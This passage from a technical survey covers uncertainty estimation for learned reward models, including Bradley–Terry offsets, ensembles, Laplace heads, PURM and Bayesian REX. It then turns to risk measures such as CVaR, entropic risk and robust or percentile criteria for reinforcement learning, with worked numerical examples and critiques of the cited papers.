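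Neither a single network's training loss nor an ensemble's guarantees an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But ensemble disagreement measures how much the prediction would change with a different training sample and different starting weights, and it normally shrinks as data accumulate. A single network's epistemic output has no comparable meaning until someone checks it against real errors.

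## Estimating uncertainty in a learned reward model

Ensembles and Bayesian posteriors also work for reward models. But comparisons between responses don't fully determine the reward, so some of the apparent disagreement between reward models can be meaningless.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the offset problem

Most reward models for language models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It converts the rewards of two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ into the probability that an annotator prefers $y$:

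$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over the comparisons, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other.

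The sigmoid function $\sigma$ accounts for randomness in human judgements. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, notes that all uncertainty about the reward itself is therefore epistemic. Suppose three reward models predict how likely an annotator is to prefer $y$, and their average prediction is 50%. The variance of the annotator's choice is then 0.25. If all three models predict 50%, all of this variance is aleatoric. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, about 0.11 of it comes from their disagreement and is epistemic. Some methods treat a small gap between two predicted rewards as a sign of uncertainty, but the average gap can be zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the models disagree.

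The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ changes no probability, so training does not determine this constant, and it can differ between ensemble members. Suppose three members assign responses A and B the rewards (2, 1), (5, 4) and (−1, −2). All three predict that 73% of annotators prefer A, yet the standard deviation of A's rewards is 3.

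Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, warn that the minimum or median across an ensemble is meaningless when the members' rewards have different offsets. In the example, the minimum always comes from the third member. The offsets also hide how much the members' real disagreement differs between responses. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 3 and are unrelated to the real disagreement, a response with a real standard deviation of 0.1 has a measured standard deviation of 3.00, and one with 1.0 has 3.16.

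Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the loss for each comparison,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

which centres the two rewards on zero. In the example, all three members would score A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. The penalty applies only to training prompts, however, so the offsets could still drift apart on unfamiliar ones. A safer measure is the spread of the differences $r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y')$ between a response and a fixed reference response to the same prompt, because the offsets cancel. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses do not have this problem.

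### Ensembles, heads and adapters

An ensemble of reward models takes the members' average score as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. With five members, the standard deviation has the same large sampling error as in a dynamics ensemble. The members are also more alike than those of a dynamics ensemble, because researchers usually start them all from the same pretrained language model and vary only the fine-tuning on comparisons. They do this because pretraining is by far the most expensive step.

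To measure the effect of shared pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the smallest models on summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful dialogue.

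When a response was selected using one reward model, other models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from different runs did. This gap persisted at every model size. An ensemble built on a single pretrained model therefore probably underestimates uncertainty about the responses that an optimiser selects.

A cheaper design freezes the language model and trains several small networks, called heads, on its internal features $z$ for each response. The large model runs only once per response, so extra heads cost little. Where the comparisons do not constrain the heads, only their random starting weights keep them apart. Ordinary weight decay would pull all the heads toward zero and erase these differences. The loss in *RewardUQ* instead pulls each head toward its own starting point:

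$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\lVert \theta^{(k)} - \theta^{(k)}_{\text{init}} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^{(k)}$ holds the $d$ weights of head $k$. In those unconstrained directions, the disagreement reflects the spread of the starting weights, which an engineer chooses.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members change the features too, with moderate compute and memory. It leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ of the language model fixed and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Each member has its own corrections and linear head.

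*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier results on reward model ensembles. In best-of-n sampling, LoRA ensembles helped about as much as fully trained ones, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. Other researchers found the members of plain LoRA ensembles too similar and added a regularisation term to make them differ more.

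Dropout needs only one trained model. One version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ implies a reward

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + c(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training and $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The unknown term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. A dropout layer just before the model's output changes the probabilities on every pass, and the spread of the implied rewards is the uncertainty estimate. As with dynamics models, its size depends on the dropout rate, and it need not shrink as data accumulate.

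### A Bayesian linear head

If the head is a linear function, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top z$, a formula can replace the ensemble. The weights start with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The sigmoid makes the exact posterior intractable, so the *Laplace approximation* replaces it with a Gaussian. This Gaussian is centred on the most probable weights, and its covariance is $H^{-1}$, where $H$ measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that point:

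$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Here $m$ is the predicted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other response. A comparison adds information only along the direction in which the two responses differ, and it adds most when the outcome is hard to predict.

Take two features, accuracy and length. The data are 100 comparisons between equally long responses, one of which is one unit more accurate, and annotators prefer the more accurate response 73 times. With $\lambda = 1$, the fitted weight is 0.95 for accuracy and 0 for length, and

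$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 21.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.047 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Features of the response (accuracy, length) | Predicted reward | Uncertainty $u$ | $u$ without the factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 3) | 0.95 | 3.01 | 3.00 |

The uncertainty about how length affects reward is high even if the training data contain many long responses, because none of the comparisons pair a long response with a short one. If a policy starts to produce longer responses, the uncertainty in their estimated reward rises almost in proportion to the extra length.

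The last column shows the effect of a common shortcut. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which reduces the computation needed to update $H$ as comparisons arrive. That factor is at most 1/4, so omitting it gives every comparison at least four times its proper weight. This cuts the uncertainty in well-covered directions by roughly half or more but leaves the uncertainty about length unchanged, so rescaling all the estimates by one number cannot make both correct.

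The formula also measures uncertainty relative to a response whose features are all zero, which is an arbitrary reference point. Two responses with features (1, 3) and (0, 3) each have an uncertainty of about 3. But they are equally long, so the doubt about length affects both alike, and the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is only 0.22. The appropriate formula for a comparison is

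$$\sqrt{(z - z')^\top H^{-1} (z - z')}.$$

*RewardUQ* instead bounds a preference probability by adding the two separate uncertainties, which gives about 6 in this example before any scaling. The resulting bound is much too wide whenever two responses share an unfamiliar feature.

The uncertainty estimate does not account for features that the frozen model fails to represent. If a response with a real citation and one with an invented citation have the same $z$, they receive the same reward and the same uncertainty, which can be low. More comparisons will not help, because the head can only fit the annotators' preference for real citations as noise. Ensembles of heads have the same limitation. *RewardUQ* found that both designs benefited significantly from using a language model already fine-tuned to judge responses.

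Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, which do influence the features. They first train an ordinary reward model, in their case one with 70 million parameters. They then approximate the reward as a linear function of the LoRA weights near their fitted values. The variance of the reward is

$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the LoRA weights and $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to them. The gradient takes the place of the features $z$.

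If each of the $n$ reward models in an ensemble predicts a reward with variance $\Lambda_i$, one estimate of the ensemble's variance is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Lambda_i$, the variance of an average of independent estimates. This formula leaves out disagreement between the members, so five members with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.2, however far apart their predicted rewards are. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because all the members learn from the same comparisons.

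### Reward distributions and human disagreement

Some reward models output a distribution for each response, described by a mean and a variance or by several quantiles. The spread of this distribution can come from disagreement among annotators, which is different from the uncertainty an ensemble measures. If half of all annotators love detailed answers and half dislike them, collecting more comparisons will not remove the disagreement, and a model that has learned it correctly should still predict a wide spread. However, the loss does not force the model to predict a wide spread for responses unlike any in the training data, just as a dynamics network is not forced to predict high noise in unfamiliar states.

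Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, developed a model of this kind, known as PURM. It has two outputs, the mean $\mu$ and the log standard deviation $\log s$ of a Gaussian reward. The probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \int \sigma(m)\; \mathcal{N}\big(m;\ \mu - \mu',\ s^2 + s'^2\big)\, dm.$$

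Sun and colleagues explain how a reward model could learn a useful variance from ordinary comparisons. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, a combined standard deviation of 2 lowers the probability of the observed label from 0.88 to about 0.78. If the model scores it 2 points lower, the same standard deviation raises the probability from 0.12 to about 0.22. Training therefore favours a large variance where the model often gets the label wrong.

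If two responses win equally often, the formula gives 50% for any variance, so that comparison alone cannot show whether annotators are all indifferent or disagree strongly.

Another problem is that the code printed in the paper averages $\log \sigma(m)$ over random draws, whereas the formula requires the logarithm of the average of $\sigma(m)$. Because $\log \sigma(m)$ is concave, any spread in $m$ raises the printed loss, even when the model ranks a pair wrongly, so the best variance is as close to zero as possible. If the experiments used this code, the variance cannot have emerged the way Sun and colleagues describe.

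PURM does not use the variance directly as its measure of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that a given variance matters less when the mean rewards are far apart. They therefore measure how much the reward distribution of a response overlaps with those of many other responses, and average the result. For two Gaussians the overlap, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2ss'}{s^2+s'^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{4(s^2+s'^2)}\right).$$

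It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that lie far apart.

This measure can fail on the responses that optimisation selects for. Suppose all other responses have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution gets the maximum uncertainty of 1, although nothing about it is unusual. A response with a predicted reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 gets only 0.35. With the same predicted reward but a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty is almost zero, so a confident overestimate would receive almost no penalty.

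To test PURM on inconsistent labels, Sun and colleagues trained it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reversed a growing share of the training labels. They measured its average uncertainty on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons. The uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels became more consistent but mostly wrong.

The out-of-distribution samples came from five datasets of mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text. Average uncertainty was 0.031 on ordinary chat and 0.046 to 0.065 on these five datasets, an increase of 48% to 110%.

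PURM's uncertainty rises with both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar text, so a high value does not identify the cause. The tests also do not show that the predicted variance contributes anything, because inconsistent labels push the mean rewards closer together, which increases the overlap even if the variances stay the same. The results are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show whether the model is wrong more often about the individual responses with the highest uncertainty.

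An ensemble of distributional models can in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as it does for dynamics models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) mentions earlier designs that combine probabilistic heads with ensembles to do this. Its own method infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in the model's input.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations and rankings

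Robots and game-playing agents can also learn a reward from demonstrations. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that a demonstrator with reward function $R$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the highest expected return available after that action, and $\beta$ describes how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) then draws samples from the posterior over reward functions. It takes a random walk through the candidates and visits the more probable ones more often. Each step requires $Q^*_R$ for a new candidate, which means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

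Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that drawing a single reward sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which has to plan for each candidate reward. Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids planning by learning from ranked trajectories, applying the Bradley–Terry model to their total rewards. A pretrained network turns each state into 64 features $\phi(s)$, and the reward is $w^\top \phi(s)$. A trajectory's total reward is therefore $w^\top \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of its features, computed once and reused for every candidate $w$. With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples of $w$ in about five minutes on a laptop.

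With enough demonstrations, ranking them can make up for their poor quality. On small grid worlds with two demonstrations, Bayesian REX did much worse than the older method. With ten or more, ranked random demonstrations were about as informative as the same number of optimal ones.

The posterior also shows how uncertain a policy's value is. Given the policy's expected feature sum, each sampled $w$ yields one predicted return, so the samples give a distribution of returns. Brown and colleagues computed its mean and 5th percentile for several policies. Policy A comes from early in training on the true game score and policy D from late in training. The "optimised" policy maximises the most probable reward function.

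| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Optimised | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, two more rankings | Do nothing | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |
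| Breakout, two more rankings | Optimised | 607 | 289 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the mean predicted return favours a policy of doing nothing, which keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps until the emulator stops it. The policy's mean predicted reward is only about 0.001 per step, and the 5th percentile is about −0.016. Over so many steps, this small uncertainty about the reward adds up to a large uncertainty about the return, and the 5th percentile shows that the policy is risky.

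The Breakout results are less encouraging. The 5th percentile ranks doing nothing above policy A, even though A scores points, and it ranks the optimised policy last, even though that policy earns by far the highest true score. The best demonstration scored only 32, so posterior uncertainty about much higher-scoring play was appropriate, but it would have led a cautious agent to reject an excellent policy.

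Brown and colleagues then added one trajectory from each of these two policies to the ranking. The do-nothing policy then ranked last and the optimised policy ranked first. These two well-chosen additions removed most of the harmful uncertainty, as new data should when uncertainty is epistemic. But the bounds still depend on good features, accurate preferences and an MCMC run long enough to cover the posterior. If the 64 features omit something that matters, Bayesian REX cannot account for it, just as a linear head on a frozen language model cannot account for what its features omit.

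### A stated reward as evidence

An ordinary agent takes a hand-written reward function literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, so a stated reward gives little evidence about situations absent from that environment.

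Let $w$ be the weights of the true reward, $\tilde w$ the stated weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. The probability that the designer states $\tilde w$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)$, where $\beta$ describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

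where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have stated. Without this term, the posterior would favour true rewards that rate all behaviour highly.

The main example in *Inverse Reward Design* is a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt to grass. The designer tests the reward on a map without lava and gives lava no penalty. No behaviour on that map touches lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward the designer could have stated. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, and the robot remains uncertain about lava. The linear head was uncertain about length for the same reason.

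The same inference helps when two sensors always agree during training. The designer may have put all the weight on one of them, but putting it on the other would have led to the same behaviour. Both possibilities are therefore equally likely under the posterior, so the robot cannot rely on either sensor alone if they later disagree.

Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible stated reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a random sample of stated rewards, or by treating the stated reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

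*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each environment. It assumes that these rewards are independent given the true reward, so their likelihoods multiply. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about the designer but allows any set of possible true rewards for which an approximate posterior can be computed.

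The offset problem also arises when an agent plans for the worst reward in the posterior. Suppose it must choose between two actions, with the features shifted so that the second action's are all zero. The second action's reward is then zero under every sampled $w$. The first action's worst-case reward is negative unless every sample favours it, so the agent nearly always picks the second. Making the first action's features zero instead would reverse this bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried several reference points, and in a preliminary comparison the average features of the behaviour in the training environment worked best.

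The model also assumes that designers make independent random errors. If a designer consistently overlooks the same consideration, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward. The model also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features. If the robot's only terrain features are colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of them matches what the designer wants, in which case the posterior contains no good candidate.

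## Turning uncertainty about models into a risk-sensitive objective

A posterior or an ensemble gives an agent many plausible models, and a policy has a different distribution of returns under each one. To compare policies, the agent must reduce each policy's distributions to a single number. A risk-neutral Bayesian agent uses the average return across all the models. A risk-sensitive agent gives bad outcomes extra weight. It can apply that weight to low returns within each model, to models under which the policy does poorly, or to both, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two policies.

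### Five risk measures

A *risk measure* turns a distribution of returns into one number. *Mean-variance* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(Z).$$

A mean-variance objective, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the return from its mean, penalises returns above the mean as heavily as those below it. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a coin flip between returns of 0 and 100 scores 50 − 125 = −75, so the agent would prefer a certain return of 0, even though the coin flip never returns less than 0.

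The *worst case* is the lowest possible return, whatever its probability. A *percentile*, which finance calls value at risk, is less extreme:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is the 5th percentile. It doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so a policy that occasionally loses 10 can score the same as one that occasionally loses 10,000.

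*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages over those outcomes:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \operatorname{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

*Entropic risk* averages exponentially weighted returns:

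$$-\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-bZ}\big], \qquad b > 0.$$

Low returns dominate the average, more so as $b$ grows. For small $b$, entropic risk is close to $\mathbb{E}[Z] - \tfrac{b}{2}\operatorname{Var}(Z)$.

### Risk within models and risk across models

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, express the attitude to risk through a utility function $U$, which is concave for a cautious agent. Write $M$ for the unknown model, distributed according to the posterior. Their two objectives are

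$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(Z) \mid M]\,\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_M\big[\,U(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid M])\,\big].$$

The objective on the left applies the utility to the return within each model, and they describe it as sensitive only to aleatoric risk. The one on the right applies the utility to each model's expected return. Luck within a model then averages out, and only differences between models count, so this objective is sensitive to epistemic risk. (The paper's general formula for it has a misprint inside $U$, but the later equations match the version here.)

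The description of the aleatoric objective is not quite right. Averaging within each model and then over the models is the same as averaging over everything at once, so the left-hand objective equals $\mathbb{E}[U(Z)]$, the expected utility of the total return. It penalises a policy whose return depends on the model just as it penalises one whose return depends on luck. An agent that is averse only to luck has to compute a risk score for each model and then average the scores. For any risk measure $\rho$, this gives three objectives:

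$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\rho(Z \mid M)\big]}_{\text{within models}}, \qquad \underbrace{\rho\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid M]\big)}_{\text{across models}}, \qquad \underbrace{\rho(Z)}_{\text{total return}}.$$

Suppose three models are equally likely. In every model, action A gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability. Action B's reward is fixed within each model, at 15 in two of them and 0 in the third. Both actions have an expected reward of 10.

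| Risk measure | Within models (A / B) | Across models (A / B) | Total return (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 5 / **10** | **10** / 7.5 | 5 / **7.5** |
| Worst case | 0 / **10** | **10** / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 25th percentile | 0 / **10** | **10** / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CVaR at one third | 0 / **10** | **10** / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Entropic risk, $b = 0.1$ | 5.7 / **10** | **10** / 7.3 | 5.7 / **7.3** |

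Every measure ranks B above A when applied within models and A above B when applied across models. When applied to the total return, CVaR at one third gives a tie, because each action has at least a one-third chance of a return of zero. Mean-variance and entropic risk rank B higher because it returns zero less often. The percentile ranking depends on the level chosen. At the 40th percentile across models, B scores 15 and beats A, because the bad model has a probability of only one third and so falls entirely below the cut-off.

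The ranking by total return also depends on how many episodes the agent runs. Suppose it commits to one action for 100 independent episodes. The standard deviation of A's average return falls from 10 to 1, because independent noise averages out. B's stays at about 7, because a model error repeats in every episode. CVaR at one third of the average return is now about 8.9 for A and 0 for B, so the two no longer tie. As the number of episodes grows, the average return under each model approaches that model's expected return, and the total-return objective converges to the across-models objective. Aversion to epistemic risk is therefore a natural choice for a policy that will run many times without further learning.

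Eriksson and Dimitrakakis test the epistemic objective with entropic risk and with CVaR across models. Their definition of CVaR selects the models with the lowest expected returns, however likely each is, although they describe it as performance on the *least likely* models. Their dynamic-programming algorithm keeps a separate value function for every sampled model, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of models. A policy-gradient version handles continuous states but needs separate rollouts in each sampled model, and drawing a model from their Gaussian process posterior takes a lot of computation.

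The experiments only weakly support the objective. In a grid world, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one. In an option-pricing task, agents with $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$ behaved much like an ordinary policy-gradient agent. The agent with $b = 0.001$ was overly cautious, although the formula predicts that it should be the closest of the three to risk-neutral. Training noise may explain this, since Eriksson and Dimitrakakis name high variance as a problem to fix.

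### Static and dynamic risk

A *static* risk measure scores the total return once, from the start of the episode. This can lead an agent to make a plan that it later wants to abandon, a problem called *time inconsistency*. Suppose a coin flip gives a reward of 100 or 0. If the agent gets 0, it can take a certain 5 or flip again for 0 or 20. Before the first flip, an agent that maximises CVaR at one half considers the average of the worst half of outcomes, which are those where the first flip gives 0. Flipping again gives 10 on average in that half, so the agent plans to flip. Once the first flip has given 0, the worst half of the remaining outcomes averages 0 if the agent flips again and 5 if it doesn't, so it takes the 5.

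The agent can keep to its plan if it remembers how unlucky it has been. After the loss it is in the worst half of outcomes, so the CVaR level for the rest of the episode should rise from one half to one, where CVaR is the ordinary average. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) builds on a method that adds this level to the state. Dynamic programming then works, but the state space gains a continuous dimension.

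A *dynamic* risk measure avoids the conflict by scoring every step:

$$\rho\big(r_0 + \gamma\,\rho(r_1 + \gamma\,\rho(r_2 + \dots))\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. An agent that applies CVaR at one half in this way plans from the outset to take the certain 5. The drawback is that the caution compounds. Over ten fair coin flips, the score depends only on the unluckiest sequence, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A static CVaR at one half would average over half of all the sequences.

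Entropic risk is an exception because, without discounting, applying it at every step gives the same result as applying it once to the total return, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. For the same reason, applying entropic risk within each model and then across models with the same $b$ gives the values in the table's total-return column.

### Risk aversion as a game against an adversary

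CVaR has a second definition, which connects risk aversion to robustness against a wrong model:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[wZ] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1.$$

An imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $w$ to make the average return as low as possible. Each weight can be at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the adversary can raise the probability of B's bad model from one third to one, so B scores 0. With $\alpha = 1/2$, it can raise that probability only to two thirds, so B scores 5.

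A definition of this form exists for every *coherent* risk measure. Coherence requires four properties, here stated for returns:

- Multiplying all returns by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- A policy that never pays less than another does not score lower.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.
- Two bets held together score at least the sum of their separate scores.

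The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all four. Mean-variance violates the second, as the coin flip between 0 and 100 shows. Percentiles violate the fourth, and entropic risk violates the first. Entropic risk still has an adversary, one that can reweight outcomes without a fixed limit but incurs a penalty of $1/b$ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original.

In a Markov decision process, reweighting outcomes means changing the transition probabilities. An agent that maximises CVaR in a single model therefore behaves like one that maximises average return while an adversary changes those probabilities. The adversary can't multiply the probability of any complete trajectory by more than $1/\alpha$. The resulting policy protects against both bad luck and modelling errors within this limit.

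This robustness is limited because the size of the permitted distortion depends on $\alpha$, not on how much data the agent has. The adversary also cannot make an event possible if the model gives it zero probability, because zero times any weight is still zero. If the agent's only model predicts that B always pays 15, B's CVaR is 15 at every level, although the true payment may be 0. CVaR cannot account for this error when the agent has a single overconfident model, so the agent needs several models to represent epistemic uncertainty.

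### Robust decision processes and percentile criteria

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of a set of possible transition functions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds this set from past observations, without needing a prior, as a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability.

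Finding the worst transition function is easy if the adversary may choose separately for every state and action, because dynamic programming then needs only a small extra minimisation in each update. But this freedom can make the agent very cautious. If ten independent parameters each have a 5% chance of being as bad as the adversary assumes, the chance that all ten are is about one in ten trillion.

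A *percentile criterion* allows the agent to disregard the least favourable models. It maximises a guaranteed level $y$ of expected return:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_M\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid M, \pi] \ge y\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This is the percentile across models from the earlier table, maximised over policies. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied such criteria for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions. They found that some forms can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

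Uncertain rewards can be easier to handle than uncertain transitions, as the case of Gaussian rewards shows. If the transitions are known, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. A Gaussian posterior over the rewards then makes the expected return Gaussian too. Its 5th percentile is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, which standard convex solvers can maximise. If the transitions are uncertain, the weights are uncertain too. Maximising the percentile is then NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A second-order approximation in the parameter errors is practical for around 1,000 states.

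Other criteria for the same uncertainty are optimised approximately to save computation. Chen and Bowling's *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* defines a broad family of percentile measures and identifies a subclass that can be approximated in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the unknown model fixed throughout an episode, as the TS∞ rollouts of PETS do. Optimising its criterion is also NP-hard, so the paper gives an exact integer program for small problems and approximates larger ones with a robust decision process.

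### Separate weights for the two kinds of uncertainty

Instead of choosing between the kinds of uncertainty, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give each its own weight. Written for rewards instead of their costs, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - \sum_t \sqrt{\,w_e^2\,\operatorname{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid M]\big) + w_a^2\,\mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}(r_t \mid M)\big]\,}.$$

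The weights $w_e$ and $w_a$ set the aversion to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively. In a single choice between A and B, the penalty is $10\,w_a$ for A and about $7.1\,w_e$ for B.

Depeweg and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network that also receives a random input. Uncertainty about the network's weights is epistemic, and the random input represents noise, which need not be Gaussian. Each estimate of the objective uses $M \times N$ rollouts, $N$ for each of $M$ sampled sets of weights. Unlike a percentile criterion, the objective is differentiable and works with a neural-network policy and continuous states.

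They trained policies offline on two simulators, and no single pair of weights on epistemic uncertainty and noise suited both. On an industrial control benchmark, the policy that ignored risk did much worse than the model predicted, and the gap widened after about 20 steps. Penalizing only epistemic uncertainty brought predicted and actual costs close together and lowered the actual cost. Setting the noise weight $w_a$ to 0 gave the best trade-offs between cost and model error, and any aversion to noise made performance worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came with $w_a = 7.5$. The noisy regions there are the ones where turbulence strongly affects the cost, so avoiding them was useful in itself.

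The penalty adds up the risk of each step. Depeweg and colleagues justify this by noting that low risk at every step ensures low total risk, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose an episode consists of 100 choices of A or 100 choices of B, and both weights are 1. The penalty is 1,000 for A and 707 for B, so the agent chooses B. But the standard deviation of the total return is only 100 for A, because good and bad luck largely cancel across steps, and 707 for B. Setting $w_a$ to zero removes this distortion in this example, which may be one reason to weight epistemic uncertainty more heavily in long tasks.

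Weighting the two kinds of uncertainty separately also requires splitting them accurately. Depeweg and colleagues found that their training method produced a split similar to that of a slow but more exact sampler, while standard variational training did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) confirms the difficulty, reporting that the same kind of network with standard variational training reconstructed the training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately.

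### Agents that expect to learn

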